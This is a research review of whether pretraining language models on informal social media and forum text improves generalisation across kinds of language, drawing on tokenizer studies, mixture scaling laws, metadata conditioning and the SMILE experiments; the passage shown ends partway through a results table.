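# Does Training Language Models on Informal Web Text Help Them Generalise Across Kinds of Language?

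## What informal text is and what it would mean to generalise from it

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely one piece of text is to follow another. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing writing, and the kinds of writing in that collection affect what the model can do. Some of the available writing is edited text, which was prepared for publication, such as encyclopedias, news, books and manuals. Much of the rest is informal text, such as the posts, comments, forum threads and chat that people write for an everyday audience without an editor. Developers have to decide how much informal text to keep. That decision depends on whether, in practice, informal text makes a model better across varied kinds of language and tasks, or makes it better only at informal language and worse at other things.

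### How a model learns from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, comes next, followed by post-training, which adapts the model to particular uses.

During pretraining, a language model predicts a hidden part of a passage, usually the next word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every option in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct answer slightly more probable. This process repeats over trillions of words. No labels mark which passages are reliable or well written, so the model learns facts, jokes and spelling habits in the same way, because each helps it predict the surrounding text. Developers can later continue this training on new text (continual pretraining)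 or train the model on examples of one task (fine-tuning).

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fit the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, to a sample of writing. It keeps strings that are common in the sample whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *SMILE* (Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a tokenizer fitted to C4, a heavily filtered web collection. The tokenizer kept "worry" whole in an ordinary sentence but cut the hashtag #worry into four pieces, and it replaced a laughing emoji in a tweet with a placeholder for unknown characters. The model using that tokenizer labelled the tweet sad, but the correct label was joy, and the emoji was a clue to it.

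A mixture is the set of sources in a model's training data and the share each contributes. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model whose pretraining mixture contains 5.9 trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) lists the shares: 76% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, about 14% from scientific PDFs, 7% from code, smaller amounts of mathematics and research papers, and 0.04% from Wikipedia. Social media is not listed separately, so any informal writing the model saw came mostly from the web pages.

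Researchers judge the result in two main ways. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ),

and a value of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The figure depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text, which makes it treacherous for comparing models with different tokenizers, and slang is exactly where tokenizers differ. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids the trouble, and the Olmo 3 developers use such a measure, bits per byte, on the correct answers to test questions. The other yardstick is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks: choosing the sensible ending of a paragraph, say, or answering school science questions. Small models often do no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so experimenters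 who work with small models have to pick easier ones.

Before using raw web text, developers filter it to remove harmful material and duplicates, balance topics and sources, and reduce copyright and privacy problems. They also filter for quality, with rules or with a classifier that scores each page. C4's rules exclude offensive language, very short paragraphs and sentences without a closing punctuation mark. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, kept only the top-scoring tenth of a web crawl that had already been filtered once. Rules like C4's also remove some casual writing, though they were not designed to. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that quality classifiers disproportionately reject non-standard language varieties.

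### What makes text informal

Nonstandard spelling is the most visible sign of informal text. *What to do about bad language on the internet* (Eisenstein, 2013) opens with tweets by well-known people, including a United States senator who wrote "naber" and "undr". Besides misspellings, *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing* (Al Sharou, Li and Specia, 2021) lists stretched words ("nooow"), emoji, slang contractions ("wanna"), phonetic shortenings ("l8r"), words disguised to evade moderators ("ki11"), platform-specific jargon, and switching between languages mid-sentence.

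Social media posts are also short. A document in C4 is on average ten times as long as an item in the collection of posts that Bashlovkina and colleagues assembled. Posts also rely on things outside the text, such as a picture, a link or the message they answer. The same researchers removed every post with an image, video or link because the words alone might not convey the meaning.

Two popular explanations for these forms are carelessness and lack of space, but Eisenstein found little support for either. He cites Drouin and Davis, who found no significant difference in literacy between people who use such forms in text messages and people who do not. To test the other explanation, he examined a million tweets from the days of the 140-character limit. If writers shortened words to fit, the short forms should appear mostly in long messages, but tweets with "goin" averaged 72 characters and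 tweets with "going" averaged 83. His own explanation is that people use these forms to set a tone, show where they come from or write down how they speak. Usage that varies with place, group and mood has patterns that a language model can learn in pretraining, whereas random misspelling would give it nothing to learn.

Dialect therefore overlaps with informality but is not the same thing. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) distinguish dialect, which depends on who is writing, from register, which depends on the situation, and period, which depends on when the text was written. A Scottish lawyer's text message and her court filing differ in register even though she wrote both. Here, "language type" covers registers, dialects, the usage of a single platform and whole languages. Grieve and colleagues argue that every language model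 is a model of whichever types its training text represents, whether or not anyone has identified them.

### Three things that get called messy

Arguments about web data often use words like "noisy" and "messy" to cover at least three largely unrelated properties. The first is informal style. The second is low information content, which means a reader learns almost nothing from the text, however well written it is. The third is corruption by machines, such as page menus, leftover formatting code, sentences cut in half or strings of random characters.

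Informal style, uninformative content and corrupted text can each occur without the others. A forum reply full of slang may explain precisely how to bleed a bicycle brake. An advertising page can be grammatically flawless but contain no useful information. A badly extracted encyclopedia article can have a navigation menu in the middle of its text. Yet *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) traces uses of "noise" for informal expressions, irrelevant text and mixed language. Automatic detection does not resolve this ambiguity either. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), sentences that three detection methods had all flagged were checked manually. The most common fault was real corruption, mostly fragments and leftover formatting, but the check found no reason for suspicion in 39% of the English sentences and 33% of the French ones.

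Al Sharou and colleagues propose instead separating harmful noise, which damages meaning or performance, from useful noise, which carries meaning a system needs, and they add that the same feature can be either, depending on the task. This is sensible advice for someone building a sentiment classifier, but a developer cannot use it to decide in advance what to put in a pretraining mixture, because whether informal text helps is the question in dispute. Developers can sort text by style, information and corruption before training anything. Under that sorting, an experiment that feeds a model random characters provides evidence about corruption but very little about Reddit.

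### How far apart the two kinds of language are

Bashlovkina and colleagues measured the gap. They took English posts, 80% from Twitter and 20% from Reddit, and set them against the English part of mC4, the multilingual successor of C4, with four million posts or documents from each side for every month from April to August 2020. For each monthly sample they fitted a tokenizer with 50,000 tokens and counted how often each token occurred. They then computed the symmetric KL divergence, which adds up, over all tokens, the difference between a token's two shares multiplied by the logarithm of their ratio:

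SKL = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q).

The divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. A token that makes up 1% of one collection and 0.1% of the other adds about 0.02. The researchers borrowed a rule of thumb under which any value above 0.25 is a significant difference. The divergence between social media and web pages was above 2.8 in every month.

Vocabulary also changed faster in the Twitter and Reddit sample, where it shifted by more than 0.25 from one month to the next, roughly twice as much as in the web pages. A model trained on social media posts therefore goes out of date sooner than one trained on web pages.

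The direction of the main figure is credible, but its size is somewhat doubtful. Because each sample had its own tokenizer, a word that one tokenizer keeps whole and the other splits counts as a difference even where usage is the same. The threshold is also very easy to exceed. Even TweetEval, a benchmark made of tweets, was at a distance of 3.89 from the Twitter and Reddit sample, further than that sample was from ordinary web pages. The comparisons that hold the test set fixed are more informative. All five collections in the SMILE benchmark were closer to the social media sample than to the web sample, but for one of them, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, the two distances were nearly equal, at 5.91 and 6.03.

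Informal text also varies from one source to another. Eisenstein compared collections by measuring the share of two-word sequences in one that never occur in another. The share was 28% between two samples of tweets from the same month, 49% between tweets and comments on political blogs, and 64% between tweets and the *Wall Street Journal* articles on which researchers at the time trained most of their language tools. Blog comments were much closer to the blog posts above them (30%) than to tweets (47%).

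Some well-known collections contain almost no social media. By Bashlovkina and colleagues' count, Reddit supplies 0.005% of C4, and Twitter, Facebook and Telegram supply nothing. In contrast, they report that Google's LaMDA and PaLM models drew half of their pretraining data from social media. Web data without the big platforms can still include informal writing, so a "web only" model may have been trained on a great many forum threads. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a lightly cleaned English web crawl in which a classifier had labelled each page by register. The crawl held about 314 billion tokens of interactive discussion, chiefly forums, and 695 billion of informational description such as wikis.

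### Changing the text or changing the model

Informal text caused problems before large language models existed. In 2013 the standard tools were separate programs for each task, and they did much worse on social media. Eisenstein reports that a leading program for labelling parts of speech fell from 97% accuracy on the *Wall Street Journal* to 85% on Twitter, and that a program for finding names fell from 86% to 44% on a combined measure of precision and recall.

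Researchers had two remedies, normalisation and domain adaptation. Normalisation rewrites the input into standard spelling before the tool processes it. Eisenstein objected that the standard is often unclear (should "flvr" become "flavor" or "flavour"?) and that rewriting destroys meaning, since "bro" at the end of an insult does not mean "brother". Domain adaptation leaves the text unchanged and retrains the tool on text of the same kind. Eisenstein also criticised this, arguing that researchers who adapted tools to "Twitter" wrongly treated it as a single kind of language. A tool that fits the average tweet can still fail on many tweets, and it becomes less accurate as usage changes.

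Pretraining on informal text is domain adaptation on a vast scale, done in the hope that broader data will fix the narrowness Eisenstein complained of. In a small study relevant to that hope, *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two older models on classification tasks in Luxembourgish, a language whose speakers learn little of its official spelling at school. On one task, recognising what a user wants, the Luxembourgish model scored 58 on standard spelling and 46 on everyday spelling after training on standard spelling alone. Training on everyday spelling alone gave 45 and 48, while training on both gave 69 and 66. Some of the gain from combining them may come from having more data, since the combined set held two versions of every example and so was twice as large. The gain also nearly disappeared in part-of-speech labelling. Normalising online comments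 made almost no difference, perhaps because the normaliser changed fewer than a third of the words.

### Four claims and how to test them

"Informal text helps models generalise" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often quoted in support of another.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal text improves performance on informal text | A model with informal text in its mixture handles new posts better than one given the same number of tokens of edited text | No gain, or a gain that vanishes on posts from a later period |
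| It improves performance on edited text | The same model also does better on news, reference works or tests built from them | Worse results; equal results would show only that the informal text did no harm |
| It helps with unseen dialects or platforms | Results improve on a dialect or platform that the training data left out | Gains only on the platforms in the training data |
| It raises general task scores | The average over varied benchmarks rises by more than repeated runs differ by chance | A flat or falling average, or a rise on one or two tasks that resemble forum content |

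The claim about informal text is the least surprising of the four, and a model could satisfy it while failing the rest. Such a model would fit familiar material well but would hardly be generalising. Researchers also study some kinds of generalisation more than others. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorted the field's studies by type and found that transfer across domains was the most common, at more than 30%, while transfer across languages was among the rarest.

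The interpretation of each test depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If informal text is added to a training mixture, the model has more to learn from, so an improvement may reflect quantity. Replacing edited text with informal text keeps the quantity equal, but a loss may then come from having less edited text. Style is also hard to isolate from subject. Forum threads differ from encyclopedia articles in spelling, topic and question-and-answer structure, and a gain from training on forums could come from any of these. In tests on unseen platforms, the test material may also have entered the training data through quotation or reposting. Bashlovkina and colleagues guarded against a simpler form of leakage by training only on posts from 2022 and testing on posts from 2020 or earlier.

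General task scores can also miss improvements in handling informal text. Myntti and colleagues point out that a model trained on song lyrics is bound to look poor on the usual benchmarks, because none of them tests anything poetic. The same problem applies to slang, because the benchmarks they used cover science, physical objects, social situations and general knowledge, nearly always in standard English. A model could become much better at following a group chat and still get the same average score.

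## Why mixing kinds of text could help or hurt

In principle, a model could learn informal text and still predict edited text almost as well, because a document's opening words usually show which kind it is. But real models have limited training data and parameters (weights), so training on more of one kind can make them worse at predicting the other. This harm is smaller when more of what a model learns from posts and threads also helps it predict books and news.

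### The cost to an ideal model

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Write F(x) for the probability that a random edited document is exactly the text x, and S(x) for the same probability among informal documents. If a share λ of the training documents is informal, a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn the weighted average

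q(x) = (1 − λ)·F(x) + λ·S(x).

The second term is never negative, so q(x) is at least (1 − λ)·F(x). Taking logarithms gives

−ln q(x) ≤ −ln F(x) − ln(1 − λ).

The left side is the mixed model's loss on the whole document, and −ln F(x) is the loss of an ideal model of edited text alone. Mixing therefore adds at most −ln(1 − λ) to the loss on any document, whatever its length or content. For λ = 0.2 that is 0.22 nats, or 0.00045 nats per token over a 500-token document, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.01. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives the general result that, for any number of sources, the extra loss on text from one source is at most the logarithm of one over that source's weight.

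For informal documents the same bound is −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats. A model of edited text alone has no such bound. If it assigns a thread zero probability, its loss on that thread is infinite. Real language models assign every token a nonzero probability, so their loss stays finite, but it grows with the length of the text. If slang added one nat per token to such a model's loss, the loss on a 500-token thread would be 500 nats higher.

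Mixing hurts the model so little because a few words are enough to identify the kind of text. Suppose a document opens with tokens that are each twice as probable in informal text as in edited text. The odds that it is informal start at 1 to 4, double with every token and reach 8 to 1 after five. After that, the model's predictions are close to what they would be if the document were labelled as informal.

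λ is a proportion of documents, while developers usually measure mixtures in tokens. If posts are a tenth as long as edited documents, a mixture with 20% informal tokens has 71% informal documents. The bound for an edited document then rises to 1.25 nats, which is still very small at 0.0025 nats per token for a 500-token document.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that language models trained on a mixture of hidden sources implicitly infer the source from the prompt. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on unlabelled data drawn equally from three artificial sources. They then compared the networks' predictions with the best possible predictions, which they calculated. After four tokens, two-layer networks were about 0.02 bits per token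 worse than the best possible, and four-layer networks were 0.005 and 0.003 bits worse in two runs. The result shows that a transformer can learn this kind of inference, but the sources had only 64 symbols and the largest networks 26 million parameters, so it doesn't show how well a large model does it with real posts.

Feder and Urbanke's test on an unfamiliar source was less encouraging, because a long prompt did not make up for what the training data lacked. They scrambled the symbols of a source so that its structure no longer matched anything in training. After 1,024 tokens, a network's loss was still 2.3 bits per token above the best achievable, close to the 2.2 bits they had calculated in advance.

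### The cost of giving up edited tokens

With a fixed training budget, every informal token takes the place of an edited one. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to many training runs, gives a rough price for that. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model named Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data.

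The published value of β was 0.28. If a model learns nothing about edited text from informal text, replacing 20% of the edited tokens with informal ones raises the data term by about 6%, since 0.8^(−0.28) ≈ 1.064.

Estimates of the exponent, β, vary. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and could not reproduce the fit. The original researchers had rounded the exponent, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The unrounded value, 0.2849, gives a rise of 6.6%, while Besiroglu and colleagues' own estimate, 0.3658, gives 8.5%. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that β barely changed when they counted the models' parameters in three different ways, but they used the same runs, so this is not an independent check.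 The value also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a separate fit for C4, with equal exponents for data and parameters. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated beyond the runs used to fit it.

A 6% to 9% rise in the data term has little effect on the total loss, because the data term is a small part of it. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives a loss of 2.37 nats per token for a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, of which the data term supplies 0.20. Losing a fifth of the tokens adds 0.017 nats, or 0.7% of the total. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, measured a rise of only about 1% on clean text even when 20% of the training tokens were random.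 Still, 0.017 nats is nearly forty times the increase for the ideal model at the same λ.

Assuming that nothing carries over from informal to edited text is surely too pessimistic. Let r be the number of edited tokens that one informal token is worth for learning edited text. The data term then changes by a factor of (0.8 + 0.2r)^(−β). With β = 0.28, it rises by 6.4% at r = 0 and by 3% at r = 0.5. It doesn't change at r = 1, and above that, informal text is a better use of the budget than more edited text. Much of the disagreement about informal data is about the value of r, which surely differs between a repair forum and a stream of one-line reactions.

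By the same arithmetic, a small amount of informal text is better than none. If informal text follows a similar law, raising its share from 1% to 10% cuts the data term on informal text by 48% and raises the one on edited text by at most 2.7%. Going from 10% to 20% cuts the informal term by only 18% and raises the edited term by up to 3.4%. A developer can avoid the increase on edited text by keeping all of that text, adding informal text to it and training for longer. This option matters most when fresh edited text has run out and the alternative is to repeat it.

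### Scaling laws for mixtures

The Chinchilla formula treats all tokens alike. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the share h_i of each source i:

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i·h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

C_i measures how useful source i is for predicting the test text, and γ_i measures how that usefulness changes with the source's share. Each kind of test text has its own constants, so forums could have a high C for predicting other forums and a low one for predicting encyclopedias. In effect, C takes the place of r and gives experimenters a way to measure it.

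Shukor and colleagues fitted the law to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on varying shares of seven sources, then used it to predict the loss of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 0.31% on C4 and 0.36% on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites and the most forum-like of the seven. On Wikipedia it was 4.45%, far larger than the 0.7% effect calculated above. The law is accurate enough to rank very different mixtures, but its error could easily hide the effect of a modest amount of informal text on the loss on encyclopedia text.

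The share of training text drawn from each source does affect the finished model. Shukor and colleagues trained four models with 7 billion parameters on different shares of the same seven sources. They tuned one model's shares to help it predict a small, high-quality set of text for training assistants. That model had a median score of 58 on a suite of tasks, against 53 for equal shares and 52 for the collection's natural shares.

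They interpret the mixture term as a loss that would persist in an infinitely large model with infinite data, which is harder to accept. The bound for the ideal model implies that almost no loss should persist for a source with a decent share of the data. With seven equal sources, the limit is ln 7, or 1.9 nats per document. The term more likely includes losses that shrink as models grow, which would make it unsafe to extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested.

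### Sources that compete for capacity

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a mechanism for such a shrinking cost. They picture what a model can learn as a long list of skills, running from very common ones such as basic grammar to rare, specialised knowledge. All sources share the common skills, and each rare skill belongs to a single source. A model has room for only so many, and training favours those that reduce the loss on the whole mixture most. More informal text makes rare informal skills worth more, and some rare edited ones drop out. The loss on source i is then

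L_i = c_i·x_i^(−b_i) + A_i·(D·h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i,

where x_i is how far down the list for source i the model gets. It depends on the shares of all the sources. The middle term is the cost of limited data from before, now with its own share.

In an extreme case, edited and informal text have equally long lists of rare skills with nothing in common. With b set to 0.35, close to Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent for model size, the best division of capacity makes x_i proportional to h_i^(1/(1+b)). If 80% of the text is edited and 20% is informal, edited text keeps about 74% of the capacity, and its capacity term rises by 11%. By the same fit as before, that is an increase of 0.04 nats per token for a model with one billion parameters, more than twice the increase from the lost data, but under 0.01 for a model with 70 billion. If this is roughly right, experiments on small models exaggerate how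 much informal text harms large ones.

Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 models of one billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. It predicted the loss on held-out mixtures with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for a version of Shukor and colleagues' law that needs seven times as many constants. They also used models of 200 million parameters to calculate the best mixture for a model of 700 million. That mixture beat the one that was best at the smaller size, as expected if capacity matters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also treats pretraining as dividing capacity among kinds of text, and found that including model size in the law in this way improved its predictions.

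None of this establishes that real sources have separate rare skills. Dai and Zheng also tested their formula on artificial data in which up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped, and it fitted about as well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of how much two sources share. The formula also assumes that rare skills never overlap, and under that assumption extra informal text can only raise the loss on edited text. Any benefit has to come from overlap, which the formula leaves out.

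### What carries over, and what short posts lack

Most sentences in a forum thread follow the same rules of word order and agreement as sentences in a newspaper, and people write about the same towns, illnesses and products in both. Feder and Urbanke's results on artificial sources suggest that transformers use such shared structure when it exists. They looked at predictions made just after a symbol first appeared, when the sequence held no direct evidence of what follows it. A trained network did 0.79 bits better than an even guess where all symbols shared an underlying pattern of preferences. When the symbols shared no pattern, it did no better than guessing, so it had not learned a false one.

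Informal text may also supply many wordings of one fact. A reference work might state once that a medicine causes drowsiness, while dozens of posts describe people nodding off at their desks after taking it. A model trained on only one wording of a fact may reproduce the sentence but fail to answer a question phrased differently. This argument is plausible, but posts also repeat mistakes in many wordings. Edited sources also paraphrase each other, so the gain from adding informal text depends on what the rest of the mixture already contains.

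Informal posts are often short, which gives a model little context to learn from. On average, a token in a 500-token document has about 250 tokens before it, compared with about 25 in a 50-token post. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, but many then block the model from using one document to predict another, in which case packing adds no usable context. Some skills improve prediction only slightly when the context is short. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, looking back to see what had followed a symbol earlier improved prediction by 0.26 bits per token after 64 tokens and by 0.91 after 1,024. Training mostly on isolated posts would therefore do little to teach a model this skill. Keeping each thread together as one document would remove much of the problem, so how a developer divides a forum into documents may matter as much as whether the forum is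 included.

### Telling the model where a text came from

If real models are slow to sort out their sources, labelling each document's source should help. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put the web address of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document. For the last 10%, they left it out so that the model would also work without it. The model never had to predict the address.

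A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tasks, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The researchers also found gains at three other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with three web collections. The final stage without addresses was essential, because a model trained with them throughout scored 50.3 when tested without them.

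The one-point gain comes from a single run of each kind, and it is uneven. Scores fell on three of the ten tasks, and a 5.2-point rise on one set of elementary science questions accounts for half of the average gain. Perplexity did not improve (13.3 against 13.2). The consistency across sizes and collections is better evidence than the one-point gain.

The finished model also answered differently depending on which web address came before the question. On a test of common sense, it got 54.7% right with no address, 53.6% with the address of the imageboard 4chan, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. The model had evidently tied different behaviour to different sources, and it did not perform at its best with an ordinary prompt. This is encouraging for keeping informal text in the training mixture, since a model can apparently learn from an imageboard without always imitating it.

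Later work tested which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model given web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, and that coarse quality scores and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer versions of those labels did speed up training, but that combining an address with a fine quality score brought no further gain by the end of training.

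A coarse label helps little because even an ideal model learns little from it. In a mixture with 20% informal documents, knowing whether a document is informal can reduce the loss by at most 0.5 nats per document on average, and the first sentence usually makes that clear anyway. A developer who only tagged documents as "informal" or "edited" should therefore expect almost no benefit. The gains from full web addresses must come from finer detail, perhaps the differences between sites.

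### What the experiments should find

Performance on informal text should improve steeply with the first few percent of informal training data and then level off. Improvement is harder on platforms or dialects missing from the training data, and depends on the structure they share with the training text. Several different informal sources should therefore help more than the same number of tokens from one platform. Deliberately adding spelling noise to the training data might also help with related dialects.

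Replacing some edited training text with informal text should slightly worsen a model's performance on edited text, unless the informal text is rich in content. The harm should shrink as models and datasets grow, and it should be smaller when the informal text is added to the edited text instead of replacing it. If the harm grew with model size, competition for capacity could not explain it.

General task scores will be the hardest to interpret. In Gao and colleagues' ordinary training runs, 50% more data raised the average score by one point. At that rate, losing a fifth of the edited tokens would lower the average by about half a point even if the informal text were useless, and two runs can differ by that much by chance. Clear gains are most likely on tasks that resemble the informal text in content or form, such as everyday advice and question answering. Scores on tasks with long documents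 should fall most when the informal text consists of isolated posts, and much less when it consists of whole threads.

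## Models trained from scratch on social media text

Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups trained language models on social media posts and compared them with models trained on edited text or general web pages. Most of the models had between 100 and 400 million parameters and needed fine-tuning on labelled examples before they could do any task. Developers now use far larger general models, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still useful because an experimenter who trains a model from scratch controls everything it has read, including the text used to fit its tokenizer.

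### The SMILE experiments

Bashlovkina and colleagues at Google ran the most complete set of these comparisons. They used the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a model that takes text as input and produces text as output. T5 is pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. Every model trained on the same amount of text, about 275 billion tokens (262,144 steps, each with 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens). The training text was either C4 (a corpus of web pages), a collection of six billion social media posts, or a mix of the two. Twitter supplied 51% of the posts, Reddit 26%, Facebook 23% and the messaging service Telegram 0.1%.

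The researchers then fine-tuned each model separately on the eleven tasks of their SMILE benchmark. Seven use tweets and test whether a model can recognise features such as irony, hate speech or the writer's stance on an issue. The other four are detecting toxic comments on news sites, telling positive from negative reviews on Yelp, labelling emotions in Reddit comments, and writing a title for a Reddit post. The overall score is an unweighted average of the eleven, so it mostly measures performance on tweets.

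| Share of social text in pretraining | SMILE average | Average of the seven Twitter tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (C4 only) | 62.39 | 62.26 |
| 20% | 66.30 | 67.83 |
| 50% | 66.55 | 68.28 |
| 80% | 66.63 | 67.95 |
| All | 66.12 | 67.66 |

(The paper prints the two shares under a reversed heading, but the row for the ordinary C4 model shows the right order.)

The model trained with 20% social text scored 3.9 points higher than the model trained on C4 alone, and the best mixture scored 4.2 points higher. The scaling laws for mixtures predict such diminishing returns. Most of the gain came from a few Twitter tasks. At 20% social text, the score rose by 8.6 points on hate speech, 8.5 on irony and 7.4 on emotion, but by only 0.2 on Yelp reviews, where the C4 model was already right 97% of the time.

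The ranking of the three mixtures is much less certain. Across twelve rounds of fine-tuning, the 80% model's average had a standard deviation of 0.14, which doesn't include variation between pretraining runs because the researchers did not repeat pretraining. The 80% mixture also leads only because of one task, identifying emotions in Reddit comments, where it gained 4.6 points over C4 while the other two mixtures and the all-social model gained between 1.4 and 1.5. Without that task, the 50% mixture comes first, with an average gain of 4.4 points against 4.2 for both the others. Any share of social media text from 20% to 80% therefore seems to have worked about equally well.

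The order of the text also mattered. For all the mixtures in the table, the model was trained on C4 first and then on the posts. Bashlovkina and colleagues also tried two other schedules for the 50% mixture. Keeping the proportions constant throughout scored 65.96, and shifting gradually from C4 to posts scored 66.38. The constant mixture was therefore no better than social text alone, and C4 helped only when most of it came early. A test made of social media posts naturally favours a model that has just been trained on them. None of the runs finished on C4, so the experiment doesn't show how the reverse order would affect performance on edited text.

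### How much of the gain came from the tokenizer

Each mixture in the table had its own tokenizer, fitted to that mixture. The 3.9-point gain from the first fifth of social text therefore reflects changes to both the tokenizer and the training data. Bashlovkina and colleagues tested these changes separately in another set of runs. Fitting the tokenizer to posts raised the SMILE average by 1.83 points even when the model was trained only on C4, and training on posts with the C4 tokenizer raised it by 2.77. Making both changes raised it by 3.73, less than the sum of the separate gains, so they partly fix the same problem.

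Comparing two half-and-half models, both trained on C4 first and posts second, gives a similar figure. The one with the C4 tokenizer scored 2.27 points above the baseline, and the one with a tokenizer fitted to both kinds of text scored 4.16 points above it. A developer who adds posts to an existing model without changing its tokenizer should expect a gain closer to 2.27 points.

Part of the tokenizer's contribution came from fixing a flaw in the C4 tokenizer, which turned many emoji into a placeholder. When the researchers replaced its 256 rarest tokens with single bytes, the units computers use to store text, the C4 model could process any string. It gained 0.87 points without seeing any social media text in pretraining. The same change slightly lowered the score of the model trained on posts, from 3.73 points above the baseline to 3.47. Almost half of the tokenizer's 1.83-point contribution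 may therefore have come from making emoji and other rare characters visible to the model.

Current tokenizers mostly lack this fault, because they break unfamiliar strings into bytes. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, studied these newer tokenizers and found much smaller effects. They trained separate tokenizers on Twitter, Wikipedia and abstracts of medical papers. The Twitter tokenizer kept "lmao" whole and split "precursor" into three pieces, while the Wikipedia tokenizer did the opposite. They then used each tokenizer to pretrain a separate copy of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on the same varied text.

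On tasks about meaning, the three models scored almost the same, from 76.1 to 76.2. These tasks came in standard English, with added typing errors, and with simulated dialect features. On tasks about form, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author, the model with the Twitter tokenizer scored slightly higher (63.4) than those with the medical abstracts tokenizer (63.0) and the Wikipedia tokenizer (62.8).

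The Twitter tokenizer lost its small lead on form when Wegmann and colleagues pretrained on books and web pages instead. The Wikipedia tokenizer then scored higher on form (63.7 against 63.0), and the Twitter tokenizer scored higher on meaning (77.8 against 76.8). The Twitter tokenizer's lead on meaning held for standard English as well as for misspelt and dialect text. With one pretraining run per tokenizer, a difference of a point is weak evidence in either direction. But fitting the tokenizer to tweets did not lower performance on standard English in either set of runs.

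### Transfer to other platforms

Bashlovkina and colleagues also trained three models on posts from a single platform each. On the seven Twitter tasks, the C4 model averaged 62.3, the Facebook model 66.2, the Reddit model 66.8 and the Twitter model 68.1. Training on Facebook posts therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from training on tweets, and training on Reddit posts gave about three quarters. This is good evidence that informal text helps a model on a platform missing from its pretraining data. However, all the models were fine-tuned on labelled tweets, and some of the gain must again come from tokenizers that can represent emoji.

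The same runs gave little evidence that training on a mix of platforms helps. The model trained on all the platforms scored about 0.1 points higher than the Twitter model when each platform in the benchmark counted equally. On the two Reddit tasks, all the models scored within a point of each other, and the one trained on Reddit alone scored slightly lower than the one trained on Facebook.

Variety in the training text looks more useful when models are tested on a larger set of tasks. Guo and Sarker (2023) trained SocBERT from scratch on 20 gigabytes of tweets and 54 gigabytes of Reddit comments. They compared it with BERTweet, an earlier model trained only on tweets, on 40 classification tasks from six platforms, many of them about health. BERTweet did better on 17 of the 22 Twitter tasks. SocBERT did better on seven of the 12 tasks from Reddit and the patient forum MedHelp, including four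 of the six from MedHelp, which was not in either model's training data. These counts are small, but SocBERT was at a disadvantage because BERTweet had processed about eight times as many training sequences.

Tweets may also be a poor choice of informal text even for a model that will be used on Twitter. Dai, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effective Selection of Pretraining Data*, trained one model on 60 million tweets (0.9 billion tokens) and another on five million Yelp reviews (0.6 billion), which they called forum text. Both models started from BERT's finished weights, so this was continual pretraining and not training from scratch. On four tasks made of tweets, the review model did better on three:

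| Task on tweets | BERT | After tweets | After reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about airlines | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| Reports of drug side effects | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
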